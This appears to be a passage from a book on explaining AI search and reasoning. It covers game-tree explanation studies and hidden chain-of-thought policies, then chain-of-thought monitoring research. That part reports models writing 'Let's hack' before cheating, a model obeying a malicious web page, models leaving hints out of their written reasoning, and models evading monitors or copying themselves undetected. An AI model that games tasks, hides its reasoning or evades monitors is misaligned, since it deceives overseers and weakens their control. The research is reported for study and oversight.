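People can also use a search tree to find flaws in a program's reasoning. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used a tree from a pruned minimax search instead of Monte Carlo trials. The program played Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers had built, in which each player buys soldiers to attack the other's bases. It had learned on its own to predict the result of each purchase. It looked two turns ahead, considering 20 of its own options and 10 of the opponent's on the first turn,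 then 5 and 3 on the second, for up to 3,000 final positions per decision.

Five people who had helped build the system spent about four hours looking for errors. They concentrated on games the program had lost, especially the moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. In one search tree, the program predicted that a damaged base would recover, which the rules don't allow. In another, it predicted that the opponent would have soldiers that the opponent had no building to produce. It also sometimes kept predicting moves after its own base had been destroyed, and so estimated some chance of winning a game it had already lost.

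An ordinary list of moves would not have revealed these mistakes. Once the team could describe one, they wrote a script to look for bases that recovered, and found that in four of six lost games the program had predicted such a recovery just before its defeat.

The study had no comparison group, and the participants knew the system unusually well, so it doesn't show whether ordinary players could find such flaws. The program also described each position in terms people could read, such as the number of soldiers and the health of each base. Lam and colleagues expect trees to be much harder to check when a program invents its own description. The team also couldn't have found every kind of mistake this way. The program sometimes had tens of thousands of possible purchases and ranked them before the search began, so if it wrongly placed a good one outside the top 20, the tree contained no sign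 of the mistake.

### Explanations that people liked

In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) tested what kinds of explanation people find useful. Their program used Monte Carlo tree search to play SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of coloured blocks from a board and scores more for larger groups. Some explanations reported statistics, for example that the program had evaluated the recommended move 3,307,849 times and could reach a score of 1,481. Others described the board, for example that the move left bigger groups of one colour than the alternatives did. A third type combined the two.

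Twenty-two people, mostly AI experts who were new to SameGame, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness. Explanations using only statistics averaged 2.47, those describing the board 3.79, and those using both 3.50. Statistics about only the recommended move scored lowest, at 2.05, while a combination of statistics and board features that compared the move with its alternatives scored highest, at 4.00. Each kind of explanation appeared with a different board, so some of the difference in scores may have come from the boards.

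The popular explanations were not necessarily the most faithful. The program picks moves by the scores it reaches in its simulations, while bigger groups are a feature that the researchers thought players would understand. The two are related because the simulations favour building large groups, but the program could recommend a move for a reason that none of the listed features captured.

The researchers also wrote one deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for another. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, well above the average for honest statistics. Sironi and colleagues suggest that its length made it look thorough and discouraged people from checking whether it made sense. They did not collect separate ratings for answers to "why" and "why not", but they warn that the program may not visit a poor move often enough to explain reliably why it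 is poor.

### Getting more from the same trials

Many Monte Carlo programs already collect extra statistics to guide their search. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) uses these statistics to explain moves. Its program can play more than 1,400 games without special knowledge of any of them. In one position from Breakthrough, a board game, the chosen move had averaged 0.28 across all situations, on a scale from −1 to 1, and at least three other moves had done better. But as a reply to the opponent's last move, it had scored 0.72. A player can learn from this that the move is good now because of what the opponent just did.

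Another statistic helps assess moves that the search has rarely tried. It counts every trial in which the player made the move at any point, not just those in which it came first. In Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, one move had come first in only five trials, which gave it an estimated 20% chance of winning. The player had made it at some point in 1,090 trials, which gave an estimate of 51%. The larger sample is less sensitive to luck, but most of it reflects the value of placing the stone later in the game.

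The program's explanation for the move it chose shows how confusing accurate statistics can be. The program had run 4,671 trials on 221 possible moves and picked one with 1,111 trials and an estimated 55% chance of winning. According to the explanation, 95 other moves had a higher estimate, including one at 100%, but they had slightly worse scores on the extra statistic. The 220 rejected moves averaged only 16 trials each, so the 100% probably came from a few lucky trials. A reader who didn't know this would wonder why the program had rejected a move that seemed certain to win.

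A few results can be completely reliable, because the program also tracks the best and worst outcomes still possible after each move and can report a proven win or loss when it has searched a line to the end. In one Connect Four position, a move had a slightly favourable average of 0.2 after five trials, but the program had already proved that the move would lose. Kowalski and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and have not tested it on users. They also note that each addition can change how the search behaves, so adding statistics to help explain a program's moves may change how it plays.

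### Asking a language model about the tree

A language model can put a search tree's statistics into ordinary sentences, but it has to find the relevant statistics first. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, built a system for a transport service that assigns vehicles to passengers who book trips. The system sorts questions about a decision into 26 types, translates each question into a logical query, runs the query on the search tree, and has a language model write up the result. The researchers tested it on 620 questions, each asked three times. With GPT-4, its answers scored 72% on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 42% for OpenAI's GPT-4o alone.

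People had to write the 26 question types and their logic by hand, and would have to revise them for each new task. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tried to do without them. In their system, a language model interprets the question, finds the relevant part of the recorded tree, and writes an answer from the statistics there. If the tree has too little information about a move, the system runs more trials from that point.

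The extra trials produce a better estimate of the move, but the program didn't have that estimate when it made its decision. In the example with three moves, suppose another 64 trials raised C's average from 0.33 to 0.55. The program could then correctly report that C was slightly worse than A. However, it had neglected C because C's average was 0.33 at the time, so a faithful explanation would have to give both figures.

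Lu and colleagues tested their system with 21 questions on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. The language model correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases and the action it concerned in 15. The researchers also checked whether each final answer mentioned the agent's decision, the risks, and any action the user had asked about. Fifteen answers passed every check.

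Such checks can miss an omission, as one sample answer shows. When the user asked why the agent had chosen to go left, the system correctly reported that Left had the highest average value of the moves it listed, −0.733 after 363 trials, compared with −0.761 for Right and −0.789 for Down. But FrozenLake allows four moves, and the answer didn't mention Up. Lu and colleagues point out that a user can't tell from this whether Up was unavailable, hardly explored, or simply left out.

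The same answer contained two different risks for Down, 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. Left's risk was 58.4%, according to the answer, so if the lower figure for Down was right, Left was the more dangerous move and the argument about avoiding risk was wrong. The test used Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and a newer model would probably make fewer such errors. But a reader can catch the rest only by comparing the answer with the tree.

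### Chess ideas from the rejected lines

All these systems explain a decision in terms that people chose in advance. Those terms may not be enough to explain a program that plays better than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, although the program had never seen a human game. But in another strong chess network, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025) could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers and only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contributed more to the network's strength.

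Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They mention move 37 as an example of such knowledge. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and compared the line of play that its Monte Carlo search rated highest with lines that the search had explored and rated lower. They ignored pairs of lines with similar ratings, since the choice between them could have been arbitrary.

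AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers. For each comparison, the researchers looked for weights that gave a higher total at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected ones. They also looked for weights that gave a lower total, since a plan may work by avoiding something. Suppose the network used only three numbers per position. The preferred line leads to (5, 2, 4) and then (6, 2, 3), while a rejected line leads to (3, 2, 5) and then (2, 2, 4). A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others separates the two lines, because 5 is higher than 3 at the first step and 6 is higher than 2 at the second. The first number might stand for something AlphaZero was trying to achieve. The real lists had up to 16,384 numbers, and the researchers favoured solutions that used as few of them as possible.

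Many weightings found this way would be useless or already familiar to chess players, so the team filtered them. For each candidate concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and dropped the concept if training did not help. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts better than human games did, which left fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

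The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
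| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

These results suggest that people can learn from AlphaZero's choices, but it is less clear that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. They may have just realised that the puzzles rewarded strange-looking moves, though Schut and colleagues argue that players at this level already look for such moves. The researchers also trained the early version of AlphaZero on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less than the selected positions did. They did not run this comparison with the grandmasters, whose time was limited.

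One chess puzzle shows what a good answer to a why-not question can look like. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black would attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then brought it back to e3. The reason for not going to e3 at once becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

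Schut and her colleagues wrote this explanation after reading through AlphaZero's lines. Their method itself produces only weights and example positions. They described the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of one's own pieces, but they warn that this description may not capture it fully. Michie's chess masters had wanted the ideas behind Thompson's endgame table in words. The four grandmasters instead had to infer AlphaZero's ideas from examples, and nobody has shown that the ideas they formed were the ones that guided its play.

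## Language models that try many lines of reasoning and return one

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see only a summary of this writing, which is called a chain of thought. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said performed on par with o1. Users could read R1's chain of thought, according to the press release, which is printed in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. DeepSeek (2025) also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone with enough hardware could run R1 and keep everything it wrote.

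Both models search in the sense that they try one approach and switch to another when the first isn't working. Deep Blue kept hardly any of the positions it examined, and MYCIN never generated the drug combinations that would have come after the one it recommended. A reasoning model, by contrast, writes many of its abandoned attempts in ordinary language, so a detailed record exists at least while the model is working. Whether a user can read that record depends mostly on the company that runs the model.

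### A tree of partial solutions

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can't take back what it has written. Researchers at first got around this by adding a separate search program. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an ordinary search program that uses the language model GPT-4 to propose possible next steps and judge how promising they are.

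One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search takes three steps, each of which combines two numbers into one. These are some possible first steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
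| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The program doesn't have the information in the last column. For each set of leftover numbers, it prompts GPT-4 three times to rate reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". GPT-4 tries a few quick combinations and uses common sense, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The program keeps only the five sets with the best ratings and takes the next step from each. This is beam search with a width of five, with GPT-4's ratings as the estimate.

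Yao and colleagues ran several methods on 100 fairly hard puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 writes out its steps, then answers | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 writes out its steps 100 times, and the most common answer counts | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 writes out its steps 100 times, and one right answer is enough | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set at each step | 45% |
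| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five sets at each step | 74% |

When GPT-4 wrote out its steps without a search, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step. For instance, an attempt that begins with 4 + 9 can't lead to a solution. The search avoids this but needs many more calls to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a figure of about 70 partial solutions per puzzle with four calls for each, or about 280 calls. Later methods need less computation. For example, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports an 81% success rate on the same game with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts.

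Because the search program is separate from the model, a developer can log every partial solution, its ratings and the step at which the program dropped it. A user who asks why the program didn't start with 4 + 9 could then read that GPT-4 had rated the result "impossible". But the rating is only an estimate, unlike the limit that alpha-beta pruning proves for a rejected move. Yao and colleagues note that the ratings don't need to be perfect. The program may also drop a partial solution that GPT-4 rated "maybe" just because five others ranked higher.

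### Training a model on dead ends

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model carry out the search in its own text. They used Countdown, a version of the same game in which the target can be any number. They wrote twelve simple search programs, ran them on 500,000 problems and recorded the searches as text, including the dead ends. They then trained a small language model from scratch on these records, and a second model on the same problems with only the correct steps.

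*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of such a record, in which the goal is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5.

| The search tries | Numbers left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | reaches 13 and 7, then goes back |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | reaches 11 and 1, then goes back |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | reaches 10 |

The model trained on correct steps alone would be given only the last line of the record. A reader of the full record can tell why the search gave up on 2 × 5, and the model trained on full searches learns from the same information. On problems with new sets of numbers, the model trained on full searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%, even though only 57% of the full searches used for training had ended in a solution.

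Gandhi and colleagues then trained the first model further, rewarding it for correct answers, which added another five or six percentage points to its accuracy. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 problems selected from the training data that the search programs had failed to solve when the data was made. They solved about 4% of another 10,000 problems that none of the twelve programs could solve.

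The records leave out part of the search. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the numbers the search had reached, the checks against the target and each return to an earlier point, but omitted the estimates and the pruning so that the model could develop its own. The example above has no line for 3 × 10 = 30 because the program drops any option whose remaining numbers have a sum more than 10 away from the target, and 30 is 20 away. Dropping that option loses no solution, but the same rule would drop 20 and 2, which add up to 22, even though 20 ÷ 2 = 10, and the record would give no sign of the missed solution.

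A model that learns its own estimates is harder to explain than the programs it learned from. Gandhi and colleagues measured the overlap between its searches and each program's, on a scale where 1 means that both visited the same states. The highest score was 0.57. After the extra training, the model visited more of the states favoured by programs that aimed for factors of the target, but with one of the two training methods its searches became less like the programs' searches overall. Its text still showed where it had searched, but nobody could say which rule it was following.

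Written searches also get long quickly. With four numbers there are 24 possible first steps, then 12, then 4, which makes 1,152 sequences, and a fifth number raises the total to 46,080. Gandhi and colleagues used only four numbers because a search with five could run to 60,000 tokens, and their model could handle only 4,096.

### Long reasoning and many attempts

Current reasoning models can handle much longer texts and learn to search without copying a search program. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards good results. The model learned to correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes Claude trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that fail.

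According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. At about four characters per token, 50,000 tokens take up roughly 200 kilobytes. A record of three minutes of Deep Blue's search would have taken more than a million times as much space. Storage space is therefore no reason to discard a language model's reasoning.

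Developers can also run a model many times on the same question and return one result. OpenAI tested o1 on a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. The model got 74% right with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a separately trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts.

Suppose that 25 of the 64 attempts give the answer 204, 20 give 210, and the other 19 give various other answers, so the system returns 204. A user who sees only this answer and its reasoning will not learn that most attempts gave a different answer, or that 210 got nearly as many votes. The system has already counted the votes, so reporting them would take almost no extra work. The counts would not show which answer was right. In the Game of 24, the most common of 100 answers was correct for 9% of the puzzles,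 although the 100 included a correct answer for 49% of them.

Selection mattered even more in programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI entered a version of o1 that wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit, the maximum allowed. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could evidently write better programs than those its selection method picked.

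OpenAI now sells a "pro" mode that does extra work of this general kind on each question. The customer pays for all of the tokens but receives only one final answer. A developer who runs the attempts separately can keep the rejected answers, but if the company runs them behind a single request, only the company can have the rejected attempts, and it might not keep them.

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each a model working on one part. Suppose a lead agent assigns three others to find out why a website is slow. One of them considers five causes, rules out four and reports in two sentences that the database is at fault. The lead agent then writes its answer from the three reports. Someone who read all of the lead agent's reasoning would not find the four rejected causes, because the lead agent never received them. The operator can log the messages between agents, but would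 need that agent's own reasoning to find out how it ruled out the other causes.

### Summaries in place of the reasoning

OpenAI does not give customers the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, but developers can ask for a summary. Anthropic also offers only summaries, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. On Claude 5 and later models, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas.

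A summary may still leave out details that someone later wants to know. For the Countdown example, a fair summary would be "Tried multiplying first, then found that 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10." This explains the answer and mentions dead ends, but it doesn't show whether the search considered 2 × 3 or how close any failed attempt came. A user who has only the summary can't tell whether a missing detail was absent from the reasoning or just left out of the summary.

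Users complain in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the model o3 often returned no reasoning summary even when they had requested one. According to one reply, this was known and expected behaviour in some conditions, particularly when the developer had given the model tools to use.

Anthropic encrypts the full text of the reasoning and sends it to the developer, whose program returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. OpenAI does much the same for customers who don't want it to store their data. The customer then holds the only lasting copy but can't read it, and the company can read it only if the customer sends it back. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's programming tool had saved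 on his computer, hoping to read Claude's reasoning, and finding a 600-character encrypted signature in place of the text.

### Reasoning that doesn't survive the next question

Each time the user sends a new message, the model receives the earlier messages again, but not always its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that o3 and o4-mini lose their reasoning tokens after each turn.

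This matters if the user asks why the model didn't recommend something else. A model without its earlier reasoning has to work out a plausible reason from the conversation, as the user could. Its reply may be sensible, but it is new reasoning, like the rerun planner's comparison of two delivery plans, and may not match what happened the first time.

More recent models often keep their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards do so by default. But OpenAI removes earlier reasoning when a developer switches to a different family of models or to a less capable model in the same family. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 can read that of Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service. So if a developer asks a cheaper model to explain a stronger one's decision, the cheaper model may have seen only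 the decision. OpenAI lets developers check which reasoning it removed and why.

According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the service also ignores reasoning from earlier turns unless the model used a tool. But the developer receives that reasoning as readable text and can save it, so a person can still read it when the model can't.

Rerunning the question is a poor substitute for a lost record. As with Deep Blue, a second run may take a different path, in this case because language models choose their words partly at random. Developers used to be able to reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's recent models reject any request that changes it, and DeepSeek's thinking mode ignores the setting.

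### Compressing a long history

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works on a program for hours will eventually fill it. OpenAI's guide to long conversations describes a remedy called compaction. Once the history passes a length the developer sets (200,000 tokens in the guide's example), the service replaces much of it with a shorter encrypted item that carries forward the main facts and reasoning. The guide calls this item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

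*Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, another forum thread, quotes a fuller description from OpenAI's documentation. The user's messages stay word for word. The model's replies, tool results and encrypted reasoning go into the single compressed item.

A developer can keep everything that was ever visible by saving the original messages and tool results before compaction. According to OpenAI's guide, developers may drop older items from later requests to make the requests smaller and faster. Developers who don't archive those items lose them. Whether or not they keep an archive, developers can't see what the compressed version left out. Suppose an agent rejected a software library early on because of a security flaw. If the compressed history includes the rejection but not the flaw, the agent will keep avoiding the library after the flaw is fixed. A truth maintenance system would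 have recorded the flaw as the reason for the rejection and withdrawn both once the flaw was fixed.

### What each developer discloses

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an arrangement close to Anthropic's. For each stretch of reasoning, the developer receives an encrypted record and, optionally, a summary, which may be empty. The main developers' policies in late 2026 compare as follows:

| Developer | Full reasoning | Readable summary |
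|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | withheld | on request |
| Anthropic | withheld, with an encrypted copy for the developer | on request for newer models |
| Google | withheld, with an encrypted record for the developer | optional, and may be empty |
| DeepSeek | shown | not needed |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. The newer models hide even the summaries by default. According to Anthropic's guide, several recent models may refuse a request to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer, and the service labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction".

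OpenAI discloses more of a model's reasoning when others run the model. It has released the weights of gpt-oss, and its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host the model can pass the raw reasoning on to their users. The guide says OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its reasoning, including every rejected attempt, whatever the developer's policy.

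### Reasons for withholding it

OpenAI's main argument in 2024 for hiding a model's chain of thought from users was about safety. OpenAI wanted to read it for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. Training the model to keep its reasoning polite and within the rules might teach it to hide such signs, so OpenAI did not train the reasoning this way. It hid the reasoning because it did not want to show users text that nobody had trained to be acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that this argument assumes the chain of thought faithfully reflects the model's reasoning.

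This is a good reason not to train the reasoning to look presentable, but a weaker reason to hide it. A company could publish the text with a warning and still not train on it. If users later complained about something offensive in the reasoning, though, the company could come under pressure to tidy it up. Hiding the text removes that pressure, but then only the company can watch for the manipulation OpenAI was worried about.

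OpenAI also listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that the company didn't want rivals to train their own models on that reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, by Asimov's Addendum, explains the technique, called distillation, in which a developer trains a small, cheap model on the output of a large one. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of using distillation to create R1.

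DeepSeek's own release shows why a company might worry about revealing its model's reasoning. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models distilled from it, and reported that two performed on par with OpenAI's o1-mini. It also gave everyone permission to distil R1's output. OpenAI acknowledges the commercial motive in its current guide, which describes the removal of reasoning when a developer changes models as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic's only stated reason for summarising reasoning is "preventing misuse".

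The third consideration is readability. OpenAI included user experience among its reasons, and few people would want to read tens of thousands of tokens to get an answer. Leaving out the reasoning also lets Claude's answers start to appear sooner. These are reasons to show a summary first, but a company could do that and still provide the full text on request.

Willison, a software developer who builds programs on top of language models, called the decision "a big step backwards". When he sends a model a complicated request, he wants to know how it was handled. Anthropic's guide partly supports this complaint. It says that summaries from older Claude models begin with a few lines of more detailed reasoning, and that developers find those lines particularly helpful for improving their prompts.

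Willison also objected to paying for text he couldn't see. Both OpenAI and Anthropic charge for every token of the hidden reasoning, so customers pay for more tokens than they receive. If a model reaches its token limit while it is still reasoning, an OpenAI customer can pay for the request and get no visible answer. The customer can see how many tokens the model used, but not whether it was making progress on the problem or repeating itself.

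The encrypted copies could help with one problem from the dispute over Deep Blue, that IBM could have edited the logs before publishing them. A developer who saves Claude's encrypted reasoning has a copy from the time of the answer, which Anthropic can't later change. An outside investigator would still have to rely on Anthropic to decrypt the copy and trust that the text the company provided matched its contents.

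## The 2025 call to keep AI reasoning readable

Most users can't read a reasoning model's full chain of thought, but the company that runs the model can. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by 41 researchers (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), warned that companies might lose this ability. It argued that written reasoning gives people a rare chance to notice when an AI system intends to misbehave, and that ordinary decisions about how to build and train models could destroy that chance.

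The authors included Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Others worked at Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute, and two organisations that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. They all spoke for themselves, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

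The proposal relies on a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that a person can review the action or a program can block it. Models that cheated on a task had often written something like "Let's hack" beforehand. A model that obeyed a malicious web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." Davis wanted MYCIN's explanations to be accurate above all, but a monitor can still work when the written reasoning has large gaps, as long as the incriminating part is there.

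### Why hard tasks need written steps

Korbak and colleagues are optimistic mainly because of the structure of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce a token, a Transformer passes numbers through a stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

A model with 60 layers that can do one step per layer can't finish a 300-step task in a single pass if each step needs the result of the one before. It has to write down its result so far after 60 steps, and again after 120, 180 and 240. The text serves as the model's working memory, so a person who reads it sees results that the model went on to use.

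However, the model in this example needs to write only four of its 299 intermediate results, and it doesn't have to write them in a form people understand. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give its tokens private meanings, but they think this is unlikely by default because models first learn language from human writing.

The argument also doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, but a change in training could end this tendency. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks, such as a model copying itself to another computer undetected, would require long planning. They leave open whether this holds for the most serious harms in general.

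### Ought's proposal to supervise the process

Korbak and colleagues warn against training a model directly on how its reasoning looks, a practice that had earlier seemed like a safety measure. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which the research organisation Ought published in April 2022, places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results. At the other, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each step of the reasoning.

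Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes two versions of a program that advises a business. The outcome-based version learns from which trades, product launches and hires made money. The process-based version learns to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, with help from AI tools, thinks look good before the results are known. Ought argued that the process-based approach would let people use AI for long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where nobody can wait for the outcome, and would avoid systems that learn to game whatever measure of success they are trained on.

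OpenAI later tried supervising individual steps in mathematics. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, it reported that a scoring model trained this way was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but that nobody knew how far the result would apply to other subjects.

Ought wanted people to approve the reasoning steps, whereas the 2025 paper favors steps that nobody has graded. It raises the same concern as OpenAI, that training the reasoning directly would make it less revealing. Training the answers to please people may also make the reasoning more presentable and less revealing, because the same network writes both.

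Training that rewards only correct answers also risks making a model's reasoning less readable, because nothing in the training favours readable English. Earlier experiments had found that models trained this way can drift away from it.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" asks developers to agree on tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing, and to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It recommends that developers then consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. For example, a company whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. The paper does not ask developers to give up process supervision, which it says a developer might reasonably accept if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

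The 2025 call made no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Showing it would let users report problems but might also push companies to make it more presentable.

### The hint experiments

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* provides the best-known evidence against trusting models' written reasoning. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning said so. In those cases, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users*.

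For the other thirty, a user who asked why Claude had not chosen B would find an argument about the subject of the question. The argument might be sound, but Claude would have answered differently without the hint.

Korbak and colleagues reply that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. Using a professor's opinion takes no working out, so a model can do it within a single pass through its layers. *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*, a 2025 paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues, looked at harder tasks. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), it found that once a task is difficult enough, the model has to reason in writing and so reveals what it is doing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that MonitorBench, a later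 set of tests, similarly found models harder to monitor when a planted cue affected mainly the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the reasoning.

This reply is convincing for long plans but less reassuring for decisions that depend on one fact. A model can mark down a job applicant because of their name without any intermediate steps, and its written reasoning may mention only the applicant's experience.

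### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's researchers decided to measure monitorability instead of faithfulness because they consider complete faithfulness too strict a standard, and difficult or impossible to measure. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The model's text is not a complete account of the calculation, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

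*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes a version of the hint experiment. Its other tests measure whether a monitor can tell how a model solved a problem, or whether the model's work has some property such as cheating. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. In these tests, scores tended to rise as models reasoned for longer.

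Chance can distort such scores. For each question in the hint tests, OpenAI collected 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, and originally kept every question on which the hint seemed to have an effect. But a hint with no effect will appear to have one about half the time. In one test, models had seemed to become harder to monitor as training went on. When the researchers instead used one part of the data to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the scores, they found too few real effects late in training to report any result.

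Measurements in early 2026 were encouraging. OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Researchers also tested whether models could control their reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid "XOR", wrote that it had used the word and then used it four more times. A model that fails at this task probably can't keep a plan out of its reasoning either.

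### Whether the words mean what they say

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues doubt that people should read intermediate text as reasoning. In one experiment, they trained small Transformers to solve mazes by training them on written records of A* searches, much as Gandhi and colleagues had trained a model on Countdown searches. The trained models sometimes reached a correct solution after writing an invalid search. They then paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched records did about as well as those trained on matching ones.

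The text evidently helped these models in a way that had little to do with its apparent meaning. Anyone who read it to find out why a model had turned left would have learned nothing or been misled.

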